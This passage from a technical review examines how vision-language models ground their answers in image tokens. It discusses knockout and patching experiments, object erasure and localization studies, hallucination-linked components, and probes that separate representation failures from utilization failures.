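A small knockout effect can also occur when the model normally reads the object directly but switches to another route once that one is blocked. Salazar and colleagues tested for this in Qwen3-VL-4B by combining knockouts with activation patching. They again copied the question tokens' hidden states from a run on one image into a run on another, here at every layer, so that the image tokens and the question tokens supported different answers. If the model answers from the image tokens in this conflict, it normally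 uses the direct route. If it follows the question tokens, it normally uses the indirect one. In separate runs, they blocked each route at all layers. The results for natural images were:

| Task | Answers that followed the image tokens in the conflict | Change in accuracy when the last position couldn't read the image | Change in accuracy when the question tokens couldn't read the image |
|---|---|---|---|
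| Naming an object | 97% | +1.4 points | −2.7 points |
| Relation between two objects | 9% | −1.5 points | −34.9 points |
| Position of an object in the image | 10% | +3.6 points | −18.3 points |

When naming objects, the model used the direct route in almost every conflict but lost no accuracy when that route was blocked. A researcher with only the knockout result would have concluded that the model doesn't use the route. Salazar and colleagues therefore distinguish using a route from needing it, and argue that knockouts test only whether the model needs it.

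The route also depends on the prompt. When the prompt listed the possible answers, object naming shifted toward the question's tokens. Rewording the prompt without changing the task didn't have this effect. Two GQA operations can therefore differ in their direct effects partly because of how their questions are phrased. For example, "Is the chain black or yellow?" lists the possible answers, while "What color is the cart?" doesn't.

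The fallback route may not run entirely through the question's words. Salazar and colleagues did not block the formatting tokens that mark the start and end of a turn, so image information could still reach the last position through them. They give this as a possible reason why blocking the last position's access to the question also caused only a small drop, at most 1.6 points. Their test of the direct route left these tokens unblocked too. But their earlier test with noise images showed that the question tokens' states alone are usually enough for the model to name an object, so the question tokens can serve as a fallback.

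Abhinandan and colleagues describe a similar limit in a different experiment, which blocked the answer position from attending to the question. Punctuation and other tokens between the question and the answer could still attend to the question and pass on its content. The researchers conclude that their knockout measures only what direct attention adds to the information arriving by other paths.

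Swapping the content a route carries, instead of blocking the route, makes a fallback less likely to interfere. Partway through an answer, Osaka and colleagues replaced the stored keys and values of the image tokens with those from another scene. The swap moved the model's count toward the correct count for the other scene, but the effect was smaller once the model had written down the colors it needed. For the cart, a comparable test would replace only what the answer position reads from the cart's tokens with what it would read from a silver cart. A shift toward "silver" would show that the model uses the direct route, whether or not it has a fallback.

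### Why the answer position's MLP can't measure grounding

For five of the seven operations, zeroing the MLP at the answer position had a larger effect than erasing the object. But this intervention disrupts everything the model computes at that position, including how it represents the question and the expected form of the reply. If that MLP helps determine that the answer should be a color, zeroing it will lower the probability of "golden" even if the model never used the cart.

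The GQA results show this lack of specificity. The average MLP effect for correct answers is 1.438 for both filter and relate, although the drop from erasing the object is 0.214 for filter and 0.894 for relate. Choose has the second-largest MLP effect but the second-smallest effect of erasure. An intervention that measured dependence on the object should not rank the operations this way.

Gupta and colleagues controlled for position by also zeroing the MLP at 13 earlier text positions. On query questions, this lowered the log-probability by a combined 1.08, compared with 1.77 from zeroing the MLP at the answer position. This shows that the answer position is especially important, but not that its MLP is processing the object.

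A more specific test would zero the same MLP twice, once with the cart intact and once with its tokens erased. If the log-probability fell by 1.4 in the intact run and by 1.1 in the erased run, only 0.3 of that 1.4 drop would depend on the cart. Zeroing the MLP at the object's positions is also more specific, because it changes only the processing of the object tokens. Gupta and colleagues use that version mainly to compare right and wrong answers.

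### Components in several model families

In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) looked for the important attention and feedforward components in five models from four families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used POPE's hardest questions. A model *hallucinates* if it says an absent object is present.

They added enough noise to the visual tokens to reduce accuracy to chance, then restored the output of one component, either the attention step or the MLP of a single layer. With $\Delta$ as the logit of the correct answer minus that of the incorrect one, the component's effect is

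$$\text{IE} = \Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupt}}.$$

They labeled a component as *grounding* if its effect was clearly larger when the model had answered correctly, and as *hallucination* if its effect was clearly larger when the model had hallucinated. Each model had between 26 and 48 such components. The grounding components were mostly in the middle and late layers, and the hallucination components mostly in the early layers and at both ends of the network. Among the 15 strongest grounding components, three from each of the five models, 13 were MLPs. The other two were attention steps in Llama-3.2-Vision, one of them in a layer that the model uses specifically to read the image. The individual layers differed widely between models, even between two sizes of InternVL3.

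Restoring a group of components together had much less effect than the sum of their separate effects. The ratio averaged 0.32. At that ratio, ten components that each recovered 1 logit alone would recover only 3.2 together. Liu, Zhong and colleagues interpret this as redundancy, with several components carrying the same information. Such redundancy would also help explain why single-layer knockouts have small effects. But a chain of components would give the same ratio. If a component in layer 20 passes its information to one in layer 23, restoring either one recovers the same signal, so restoring both adds little. Removing either one, however, would break the chain.

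Reducing the grounding components' outputs gives some evidence of spare capacity. Halving the outputs changed accuracy by at most 2 percentage points in all five models, while setting them to zero reduced accuracy to chance level (50–51%). Zeroing disables between 11 and 29 components, and the paper reports no run that zeroes the same number of random components, so some of the drop could be due to general damage to the model.

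Scaling down the hallucination components, by contrast, reduced errors. In Llama-3.2-Vision, the share of absent objects that the model said were present fell from 18.4% to 4.4%. In the other four models, it fell by 40% to 64% of its original value, and no model's accuracy dropped by more than 2 percentage points. Scaling down random components in three of the models gave no such improvement.

Although accuracy changed little, the models missed more of the objects that were present. If half of the test questions are about present objects, as is standard for POPE, Llama-3.2-Vision's accuracy of about 85% before and after the intervention means that it recognized about 88% of present objects before and only 74% afterward. The same calculation gives a decline of 2 to 14 percentage points for the other models. The intervention therefore made the models more likely to say "no" in general, and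 these components may support "yes" answers whether or not the object is there.

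## Locating an object and answering about it

A VLM could answer "What color is the cart?" by first locating the cart and then reading the color there. If models worked this way, a model that couldn't locate an object would fail to answer questions about it, and an accurate bounding box would be good evidence that the model had used the object. Two studies from 2026 tested this by erasing the same tokens before each of two tasks, giving the object's bounding box and answering another question about the object.

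### Erasing objects that the scene can't give away

*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*, by Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, tested InternVL3.5-8B and two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 on COCO photographs. In the localization task, the model had to give the object's bounding box, and its score was the average success rate at IoU thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. In the classification task, it had to list every object in the picture, and its answer counted as correct if the list included the object in question.

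A model may list a computer mouse only because there is a keyboard in the photograph. To exclude such guesses, Schaumlöffel and colleagues removed each object from its photograph and filled the gap with plausible background. They kept an object only if all three models recognized it in the original photograph but not in the edited one, which left 2,248 of 6,403 objects. They report that the models listed the missing object in the edited photographs 27% to 45% of the time. When asked only whether the object was there, the models answered yes 56% to 70% of the time.

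The researchers then replaced the object's tokens with an average vector as they entered the language model. For comparison, they replaced random tokens, and also the tokens that a gradient-based method had ranked as most important for the correct answer:

| Tokens erased | LLaVA-1.5-7B, localization | LLaVA-1.5-7B, classification | InternVL3.5-8B, localization | InternVL3.5-8B, classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
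| None | 35.3% | 58.1% | 72.6% | 83.3% |
| Object | 5.9% | 19.4% | 11.3% | 33.2% |
| Highest gradients | 15.8% | 44.0% | 16.2% | 71.0% |
| Random | 35.1% | 56.6% | 70.5% | 83.0% |

The object made up 8% of LLaVA's tokens and 10–13% of InternVL's. The comparison rows use 8% for LLaVA and 16% for InternVL.

Localization and classification both depend heavily on the object's tokens, but only classification depends on them much more than on the high-gradient tokens. In InternVL, erasing the high-gradient tokens harmed localization nearly as much as erasing the object's tokens. The harm was about equal on Pascal VOC, a second collection of photographs, where localization fell from 85.8% to 26.4% without the object's tokens and to 27.0% without the high-gradient tokens. Classification on Pascal VOC fell from 97.1% to 52.9% without the object's tokens, but only to 89.3% without the high-gradient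 tokens. A model that has to write coordinates may also need tokens that show where the image begins and ends.

InternVL still listed a third of the erased objects. Some of these may be guesses from the scene. The filter should have excluded such guesses, but it can't have used this same test on these same objects, because the models listed only 58% to 83% of the objects with no tokens erased. InternVL probably listed others using information that the vision encoder had spread to neighboring tokens, since also erasing a two-token border lowered the figure to 20.7%.

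### What determines the size of the box

Erasing the inside of the object but keeping a ring one token wide at its edge barely changed InternVL's localization (72.4%). The outer tokens are apparently enough for the model to draw the box.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues then made objects larger inside the model. They copied randomly chosen object tokens into the positions around the object, so a dog's eye might reappear below its mouth. In all three models, when they added one ring of tokens, the predicted boxes best fit the true box enlarged by one token on each side, and when they added two rings, the boxes grew to match. This is stronger evidence than erasure, because general damage could make a box wrong but would be unlikely to enlarge it by the right amount. Tokens with the object's content therefore mark how far the object extends.

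The researchers call this containerization and conclude that the arrangement of tokens within the object has little effect on the box. They tested this by shuffling the object's tokens among the object's own positions. Localization stayed at 35.3% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and fell from 47.0% to 45.2% in the 13B version. The conclusion fits LLaVA much better than InternVL, where localization fell from 72.6% to 37.7%.

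One possible reason is that InternVL's boxes are more precise before shuffling. To average 72.6%, it must pass the 0.9 threshold at least 18% of the time, even if it always passes the two lower ones. Predicting a box that tight may require information about which tokens hold the object's edges, and shuffling moves those tokens. LLaVA-1.5-7B could get almost all of its score from the 0.5 threshold. Separate success rates for each threshold would show whether shuffling mainly reduces precision.

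InternVL also shows how a second copy of an object can hide the object's role. The model receives each photograph as a small overview and as up to six detailed tiles. Erasing the object from only the overview lowered classification by 9.5 points, and erasing it from only the tiles lowered it by 6.6. Erasing it from both lowered classification by 50.1 points, so either copy is usually enough to name the object. Localization depends more on the overview. It fell by 36.4 points when the object was erased from the overview and by 9.7 when it was erased from the tiles.

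### Relations that survive a lost box

Removing an object's tokens makes models worse at both naming the object and drawing a box around it, so these results can't show whether an answer depends on the box. In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, Liu and colleagues applied the same methods to questions about the relative positions of two objects, where location should matter most.

Liu and colleagues took their photographs from What'sUp, a benchmark introduced in *What's "up" with vision-language models?* (Kamath, Hessel and Chang, 2023) and built to stop models from guessing. The photographers put the camera on a tripod and moved household objects, so that a mug appears on, under, left of and right of the same table. Every relation occurs equally often for every pair of objects, so a model given only the text scores 25%, the same as chance. Liu and colleagues left out the "on" and "under" photographs,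 keeping 206 of an object beside a table or chair and 408 of two objects on a black tabletop, one left of, right of, in front of or behind the other. The model picks one of four relations between the *target*, such as the mug, and the *reference*, such as the table.

The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B were:

| Tokens erased | Target's box | Reference's box | Relation | Relation with as many random tokens erased |
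|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 86.6% | 96.1% | – |
| Inner part of target | 84.6% | 86.8% | 95.9% | 96.0% |
| Target | 19.6% | 86.3% | 94.8% | 95.4% |
| Target and one-token border | 2.6% | 84.7% | 89.7% | 94.5% |
| Reference | 84.3% | 25.6% | 95.8% | 95.0% |
| Reference and one-token border | 83.3% | 4.3% | 92.8% | 95.1% |

When the target's tokens were erased, the model lost about three quarters of its correct target boxes but only about 8 of its 590 correct relations. When the same number of random tokens were erased instead, it lost about half as many. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model can state a relation from a coarse layout, without an object's exact box.

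Their own results don't support their further claim that precise localization comes from evidence inside the object. Erasing the inner part, which holds about half of the target's tokens, didn't change the box score at all. As in InternVL, the box failed only when the outer tokens were erased too.

### Where else the relation could come from

The evidence for this dissociation comes almost entirely from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. LLaVA-1.5-7B also kept its relation accuracy when the target object was erased, but it scored only 24.8% with the object in view. It couldn't answer the questions in the first place, so its stability isn't evidence of a dissociation. A third of the correct answers in this selection are "left", so a model that always answered "left" would score 33%. LLaVA-1.5-13B started at 40.2%, only about 7 points above that baseline, so it had little accuracy to lose.

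The lost boxes may also overstate how much information erasure removed from Qwen. A predicted box with the right center but twice the true width and height has an IoU of 0.25 and fails at every threshold, yet it still shows which side of the table the mug is on. The average distance between the centers of the predicted and true boxes would show whether erasure removed the object's location or only its outline.

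When the mug is erased, the uniform block left in its place could itself show that something stood to the left of the table. Qwen doesn't seem to draw its boxes around such blocks. The erased block extends less than one token beyond the object on each side, so a box around it would usually pass the 0.5 threshold and give a score of at least 33%, but the actual score was 19.6%. However, telling left from right takes much less precision than drawing a box. Erasing scattered random tokens doesn't control for this. A better control would also erase an equal block on the other side of the table, which would make it ambiguous which block had held the mug and leave the other evidence in place.

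The other object could also reveal the relation, because Liu and colleagues erased only one object at a time and left its partner visible. If the photographers centered each pair on the black tabletop, a bowl in the left half of the picture means that its partner was on the right. This explanation works less well for the photographs with furniture. Cui, Prakash and colleagues, who used the same benchmark, describe the table or chair as central. If so, its position doesn't reveal which side the mug is on. Qwen made about 32 errors in all with the target erased, so even if all of them were on the 206 furniture photographs, it got at least 84% of those right. The answer must have come from something other than the furniture's position, such as the erased block or the surrounding tokens, which can carry left-right order.

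Erasing the reference object is a weaker test because the model can sometimes answer correctly without seeing it. If a table is in the middle of the picture and a mug is on the left side of the frame, the model can correctly answer that the mug is left of the table by using only the mug's position.

Liu and colleagues prepared photographs with the target painted out, but they don't seem to have used them to filter the results above. The 614 photographs are essentially all the benchmark has for these relations, and the reported percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 614, such as 582 for 94.8%. The painted-out photographs would be more useful as a separate test. They contain no erased block and no trace of the target from the encoder, so relation accuracy on them would show how much the rest of the picture reveals about the relation. For a later analysis, the researchers selected up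 to 50 pairs in which painting out the target made the relation answer worse, which shows that such cases exist but not how common they are.

Their attention knockout also suggests that the erased tokens still contributed. They blocked every token after the image from attending to the object's tokens, in all layers at once. In Qwen, this lowered relation accuracy more than blocking any group of four layers or blocking random tokens did. Erased tokens keep their place in the image, and the language model's layers can write new information into them from earlier tokens. A knockout makes both the position and the new information unavailable to the tokens after the image. If the knockout covered both objects at once, the loss of the second object could explain part of the difference.

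Qwen can therefore state a relation without the information it needs to draw an accurate bounding box. The experiment doesn't show that Qwen can do so without information about roughly where the object was, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that it does.

### Boxes and left-right answers may use different position signals

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, studied a source of position information that acts before Liu and colleagues erase anything. The vision encoder gives each patch a code for its row and column. Cui, Yang and colleagues left every pixel in place and changed only the column codes, so that column $w$ in a grid $W$ columns wide became

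$$w' = W - 1 - w.$$

With the edit, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the same answer as it did for a photograph that really was flipped on 93.2% of 383 left-right questions, compared with 8.6% without the edit. Among questions it answered correctly for both the original and the flipped photograph, the edit changed 95.4% of the left-right answers and 5.1% of the up-down answers.

Shifting the columns by half the grid flipped 78% to 84% of the answers across four models, but with two options, any disruption of the codes can flip an answer. Random rearrangements are more informative because some reverse the order of the two objects and others keep it. Those that reversed it flipped 19 to 31 percentage points more answers, so the answers partly follow the objects' order in the code.

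Reversing the left-to-right order in which the visual tokens enter the language model changed only 2% to 3% of the answers in Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3-2B. But when Schaumlöffel and colleagues shuffled all the visual tokens at the same point, localization fell below 5% in all three of their models, while classification changed by less than 5 points. A random shuffle is a harsher change than a reversal, and the models weren't the same. Still, the results suggest that a model gets coordinates from a token's position in the sequence, and gets left and right from information the encoder has already added to the tokens. That would explain how a model can answer correctly about a spatial relation even when it can't give a correct box.

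### Separate heads, shared steps

Both studies also looked for the attention heads that each task relies on. They used activation patching, with the object painted out in the corrupted run, and calculated the recovery fraction for one head at a time. Only a few heads had a high recovery fraction in either study. These were mostly in layers 11 to 16 of the LLaVA models, layers 16 to 22 of InternVL3.5-8B and, for relations, layers 16 to 20 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

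The researchers ranked the heads for each task and compared the lists. The last column gives the overlap expected from two random lists of 50, which depends on how many heads the model has:

| Tasks compared | Model | Heads shared by the two top-50 lists | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localization and classification | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 20 | 2.4 |
| Localization and classification | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 15 | 1.6 |
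| Localization and classification | InternVL3.5-8B | 18 | 2.2 |
| Localization and relation | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 7 | 2.4 |
| Localization and relation | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 3 | 1.6 |
| Localization and relation | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3 | 3.2 |

Most of the main heads for localization and classification are distinct, as Schaumlöffel and colleagues say, but the two sets still overlap about eight times as much as they would by chance. The overlap between localization and relations is much smaller, and in Qwen it is no larger than chance. The smaller overlap could mean that the tasks use different heads, or that the rankings are unreliable, because each study used at most 50 photographs per model and most heads scored close to zero, which makes their order partly random. Ranking the heads twice for the same task, on different photographs, would show how much overlap to expect when the task doesn't change.

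When Schaumlöffel and colleagues disabled the heads most important for classification, localization also fell sharply, a dependence that the lists of heads don't show. Disabling unimportant heads had little effect. They infer that the model first identifies the object and then works out how far it extends. This reverses the two-step account, in which the model must find the box before it can answer questions about the object. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that disabling the localization heads greatly lowered relation accuracy, although disabling the relation heads lowered it more. The tasks therefore share some processing of the object, even if they don't rely on a common bounding box.

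### What a right or wrong box shows

Users usually can't erase a VLM's tokens, but they can ask it for a box along with the answer. *Grounded Chain-of-Thought for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 open models this way on 994 questions, such as what color a figurine next to a computer mouse is. The models were asked for the answer first and then the box, which counted as correct if its IoU was above 0.5. LLaVA-1.5-7B got 70.0% of the answers right but only 9.8% of the boxes. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 73.1% of the answers and 64.3% of the boxes right.

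Wu and colleagues measured consistency as the number of questions with both the answer and the box right, divided by the number with at least one of them right. If $A$ is the share of correct answers, $G$ the share of correct boxes and $C$ the consistency, then the share with both right is

$$x = \frac{C\,(A + G)}{1 + C}.$$

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about attributes such as color, $A = 0.736$, $G = 0.725$ and $C = 0.598$, so $x = 0.547$. If answers and boxes were independent, $x$ would be $0.736 \times 0.725 = 0.534$. The model was right about the attribute 75% of the time when its box was correct and 69% of the time when it wasn't. On yes/no questions, accuracy was about the same whether the box was correct (87%) or not (89%). Answers and boxes were clearly related only on questions that ask what an object is, where 71% of answers were right when the box was correct and 35% when it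 wasn't.

The link between localization and accuracy is stronger when researchers compare whole models. *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) found correlations of 0.65 to 0.80 between localization scores and accuracy on four question-answering benchmarks, including GQA and POPE. A better vision encoder would improve both, so these correlations don't show that any particular answer depended on localization.

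A box that a model produces after its answer can't have influenced that answer. When Wu and colleagues asked for the box first, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's box score rose to 72.6%, but its answer score fell to 52.0%. They note that some models didn't follow the instructions in this format, so the drop doesn't prove that locating the object interfered with answering.

To test whether a model uses a region it has selected, researchers can change the region and keep the text the same. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) did this with models that include parts of the image in their reasoning, and found that the final answers depended little on the visual evidence. The test also needs a control. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) tested models that crop the image before answering, and found that even an irrelevant crop moved the answer toward the correct one, so only the additional effect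 of the real crop counts as use of what it shows. A correct box shows that the model can locate the object, but a test like this is needed to show that the answer depended on it.

A wrong box is just as ambiguous, because a model may have the location and fail to write it down. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, looked for *localization heads*, whose attention settles on the object that a phrase describes. They kept the heads that give the image a large share of the last text token's attention. For each head they marked the patches with above-average attention, grouped adjacent ones into regions $C_1, \ldots, C_N$, and calculated the spatial entropy

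$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} P(C_i) \log P(C_i),$$

where $P(C_i)$ is the region's share of all marked patches. A single compact region gives 0, and two equal regions give 0.69. The heads that most often had the lowest entropy over 1,000 examples became the localization heads.

Combining the attention maps of three such heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B gave 86.5% accuracy on RefCOCO, a standard localization benchmark. Shikra-7B, a model trained to write boxes, scored 87.0%. Yet LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote a correct box for only about one question in ten in Wu and colleagues' test. The benchmarks differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the model often attends to an object whose coordinates it can't state. Neither attention to an object nor a correct box proves that the answer depended on the object. Testing that requires erasure or swapping.

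## Evidence that is encoded but not used

When Qwen2.5-VL-3B called the golden cart "silver", the cart's visual tokens may have lacked the information that it was golden, or they may have held it and the language model answered "silver" anyway. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) calls an error a *representation failure* when the model's visual representations lack the evidence for the correct answer, and a *utilization failure* when they contain it but the model doesn't use it successfully. A better vision encoder should help with representation failures, while utilization failures call for changes to how the language model uses the visual tokens.

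Several recent studies conclude that most of the errors they examined are utilization failures, meaning that the model had the evidence it needed but did not use it. Each study infers this from some sign of the correct evidence inside the model when it answers incorrectly. The strength of that inference depends on the kind of sign.

### Attention to the right place on wrong answers

In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu and colleagues used attention as a sign that a model had encoded the evidence. They divided the average attention per token in a group by the average across the whole input, so a value of 0.6 means that the group's tokens receive, on average, 60% of the overall average. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, text tokens received more attention per token than image tokens at every depth, but the image's share grew in the deeper layers.

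To see whether this attention went to the right place, they used VisualCOT, a collection of questions for which people have drawn boxes around the part of the image that holds the answer. Deep layers gave the tokens in these boxes much more attention than the rest of the image. This was true in several model families, whether the model's answer was right or wrong.

However, attention to a box doesn't show that the model encoded its contents accurately. A model can attend to the correct line of a receipt and still misread the total because the vision encoder didn't represent the digits clearly, which would be a representation failure. Attention averaged over all wrong answers also doesn't show in what share of them the model attended to the evidence.

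Liu and colleagues then tested whether pointing out the evidence helps. They picked the 10% of layers whose attention best matched the boxes on 100 sample questions. For each new question, they averaged those layers' attention into a smoothed map and used it to darken the rest of the image. If $e$ is the map's value at a pixel, between 0 and 1, they multiplied the pixel's brightness by

$$\alpha + (1 - \alpha)\,e, \qquad \alpha = 0.5,$$

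so pixels with no attention kept half their brightness. The model then answered again from the altered image. On four sets of questions about text in documents, receipts and photographs, the share of exactly correct answers rose by 5.67 percentage points on average across eight models, with gains between 3.6 and 11.1.

Extracting attention maps from the four LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 models, half of those tested, took too much memory, so Liu and colleagues gave them images darkened with Qwen2.5-VL-7B's maps instead. The largest gain, in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, therefore shows that another model's map was useful. It doesn't show whether LLaVA-NeXT had found the evidence itself. The four models that used their own maps still gained 5.5 points on average, so using another model's maps doesn't explain the overall result.

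The prompt may explain some of the higher score, because the models were also instructed to use only words from the picture when they were given the darkened images. That instruction alone could raise the score when the answer is printed in the image. A comparison prompt with an instruction to focus on the relevant evidence changed the models' scores by less than one point, but it didn't restrict them to words from the picture.

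Even with a matched prompt, the gain from highlighting wouldn't isolate failures to use encoded evidence. The darkened image goes through the vision encoder again, and with fewer distractions the encoder may represent the evidence better. Highlighting can therefore also fix failures to encode the evidence.

### Reading the correct answer from the object's tokens

Veikherman and colleagues looked for the content of the evidence instead of its location. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B for the color, material or shape of objects in 6,074 photographs from Visual Attributes in the Wild, a dataset with labeled objects. Each question listed the possible answers: 11 colors, 15 materials or 5 shapes.

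Their attribute probe starts with the *logit lens*, which applies the model's output layer to hidden states from earlier layers. The output layer normally scores possible next tokens. When the logit lens is applied to a visual token over the cart, it ranks words by how closely the token's hidden state resembles them. The question comes after the image, so the ranking depends only on the image.

For visual token $k$ at layer $\ell$, the probe calculates the share of the competing words that rank below the correct one:

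$$s_\ell(k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}^-|} \sum_{u \in \mathcal{T}^-} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{rank}_\ell(k, u) > r_\ell(k)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{T}^-$ contains the other answers in the category, and $r_\ell(k)$ is the best rank of any spelling of the correct answer. If "yellow" ranks above 8 of the 10 other colors, the score is 0.8. Averaging over the tokens in the object's box gives one number per layer, and a small classifier turns the numbers from all layers into a yes or no. The classifier learns from the dataset's labels, which list the attributes each object has and some it lacks.

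A separate object probe tests whether the model has located the object. The most accurate version compares attention from the object's name in the question to tokens inside and outside the box. Veikherman and colleagues count the evidence as present only if both probes are positive. On held-out examples, the combined probes had an AUROC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen.

The combined probe was positive for 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. These percentages are the paper's estimates of the utilization-failure rate.

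### Bounds for an imperfect probe

The estimates would be exact only if the probe made no mistakes. Let $\mu$ be the true share of errors that are utilization failures and $d$ the share for which the probe is positive. If the probe is positive at a rate $t$ when the evidence is present and at a rate $f$ when it is absent, then

$$d = t\mu + f(1 - \mu).$$

Nobody can measure $t$ or $f$ directly, because no label records whether a hidden state contains enough evidence. But $t$ can't exceed 1 and $f$ can't be negative, which gives

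$$1 - \frac{1 - d}{1 - f} \;\le\; \mu \;\le\; \frac{d}{t}.$$

Veikherman and colleagues estimated $f$ and $t$ by altering the images and running the same probe again. They replaced $f$ with $d_-$, the share of the original errors for which the probe was still positive after they added noise to the object. They replaced $t$ with $d_+$, the share for which it was positive after they blurred everything except the object. The resulting lower bounds are 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen, which imply that $d_-$ was about 0.31 for LLaVA and 0.23 for Qwen. The upper bound excludes very little. In LLaVA, blurring the surroundings raised detection only from 86.5% to 88.8%, which puts the bound at about 97%.

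The lower bound holds only if $f$ is no larger than $d_-$, meaning that the probe must not give a positive result more often for a real representation failure than for a noisy object. This condition probably holds, because the noise was mild enough to leave the objects recognizable. Some of the noisy images therefore still contained real evidence, which raises $d_-$ and makes the bound more conservative.

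But the noise may also remove misleading cues that would remain in a real representation failure. Suppose the encoder recognizes a fire truck but doesn't encode its color. The logit lens could still rank "red" highly, because a state that represents a fire truck also resembles words that often accompany it. Noise over the truck would obscure both its identity and its color, so a test using the noisy image would underestimate how often this cue produces a false positive.

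According to the equation, utilization failures would make up less than half of the total only if $f$ exceeded $2d - 1$, which is 69% for LLaVA and 40% for Qwen. The claim that they are the majority is therefore fairly safe for LLaVA. For Qwen, it would fail if the probe were wrong about a little over 40% of representation failures, compared with the 23% that the bound assumes.

The labels are another source of error. To shorten the lists of answers, Veikherman and colleagues merged the dataset's more detailed labels, so that "beige" became "white", "tan" became "brown", and "octagonal" became "triangular". A model that calls an octagonal sign "round" is therefore marked wrong. The probe trained on the same merged labels, so it could learn to associate octagonal objects with "triangular", and the model's error would count as a utilization failure. The estimates were similar for color, material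 and shape, so the odd shape labels can't account for the whole result, but they probably raise the rate somewhat.

### When the image contradicts the language prior

In ordinary photographs, the image and the language prior often favor the same answer, such as "yellow" for a banana. To separate the two, *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* tests ten models with up to 72 billion parameters on Visual-Counterfact, a set of images with altered objects, like a blue banana. Each model must name the object's color, and its answer counts as following the image if the final-layer logit for the color shown ("blue") is higher than the logit for the usual color ("yellow"). By this criterion, the models followed the image on 58% to 96% of 493 questions.

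The paper then compares how strongly the models encoded the altered color when they followed the image and when they followed the prior. It measures this as the distance between the hidden states for the blue banana and for an ordinary yellow one, taken before the layer where "blue" overtakes "yellow". The average distance for answers that followed the image was between 0.81 and 1.20 times the distance for those that followed the prior. Encoding strength predicted whether an individual answer followed the image or the prior barely better than chance (AUROC 0.53). Probes could also recover the altered attribute from early layers, with almost the same confidence in both groups.

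The final-layer logit gap, which is the lead of the image's answer over the prior's, predicted success much better than encoding strength did. Across the seven models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, its correlation with the success rate was 0.847, compared with 0.198 for encoding strength. The paper defines success as a positive gap, which nearly guarantees a high correlation between the two. The low correlation for encoding strength is weak evidence, because seven models are too few to rule out even a strong relationship. The average distances also range from about 4 to 179, and much of this variation may come from the scale of each model's hidden states.

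The comparison within each model is better evidence, but it depends on sorting the answers correctly. By the final-layer criterion, InternVL2-8B failed on about 42% of the questions. In a later experiment on 293 of the same images, it answered 83.6% correctly before any intervention. Random sampling can't explain this large a gap, so the two parts of the paper presumably used different criteria. If the model actually wrote "blue" for many of the supposed failures, it isn't surprising that the color was encoded equally well in both groups.

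The distance also reflects every other difference between the two images, including traces of the editing, so it doesn't measure color alone. The paper acknowledges that the distance captures overall divergence and suggests more targeted probes.

To test causation, the paper uses activation patching, copying hidden states from the run with the yellow banana into the run with the blue one at a single layer. The table shows how many of 100 answers changed from the altered color to the usual one:

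| Model | All tokens replaced | Only image tokens | Only text tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78 | 77 | 1 |
| InternVL2-8B | 63 | 51 | 1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 82 | 57 | 0 |
| InternVL2-26B | 72 | 72 | 2 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 84 | 84 | 0 |

The image tokens carry color information that the answer depends on. Replacing only the last token changed at most 1% of the answers, presumably because later layers could still read the color from the image tokens. Qwen2-VL-7B also had a second copy of the color information in its text tokens. Replacing the text tokens alone changed no answers, but replacing them along with the image tokens changed 25 more answers than replacing the image tokens alone. For those 25 questions, the text tokens already held enough of the altered color to preserve the answer.

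However, this experiment doesn't explain why the model answered "yellow" for other blue bananas. The inserted states come from a picture of a yellow banana, so a model that answers from the image should now answer "yellow". The changed answers therefore show only that the model used the image when it was right. The paper emphasizes that no answer changed from "yellow" to "blue", but such a change was unlikely because the inserted states contain no evidence for "blue".

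### The opposite error

A model can also follow the image when it should follow its prior knowledge. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) tested five models of 3 to 10 billion parameters on the color images from Visual-Counterfact. They asked two questions about each image, such as "What color is this strawberry here?" and "What color is a strawberry usually?" When the object was recolored, the models answered the "usually" question correctly only 18% to 56% of the time, because they often reported the color in the picture. With the original image, they answered it correctly more than 90% of the time.

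Lietzow and colleagues then took the images for which a model answered both questions correctly and looked for the attention heads that caused the answers to differ. They copied each head's output at the last position from one question's run into the other's. Between 2.5% and 4.8% of heads had a clear effect, most of them in the second half of the network. Zeroing the outputs of the heads that promoted the switch to the usual color changed 68% to 96% of the "usually" answers to the color in the picture, but only 0.8% to 7.5% of the "here" answers changed. They conclude that these models follow the image by default and need a small set of heads to override it.

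That conclusion depends partly on how they chose the heads. As a check, they chose heads again by keeping the question fixed and changing the image between the original and the recolored version. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed when they disabled each set:

| Model | Heads chosen by changing the question: "usually" answers | "Here" answers | Heads chosen by changing the image: "usually" answers | "Here" answers |
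|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 84.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.4 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 9.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 75.0 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 32.1 |
| PaliGemma-3B | 95.9 | 0.8 | 35.7 | 17.4 |
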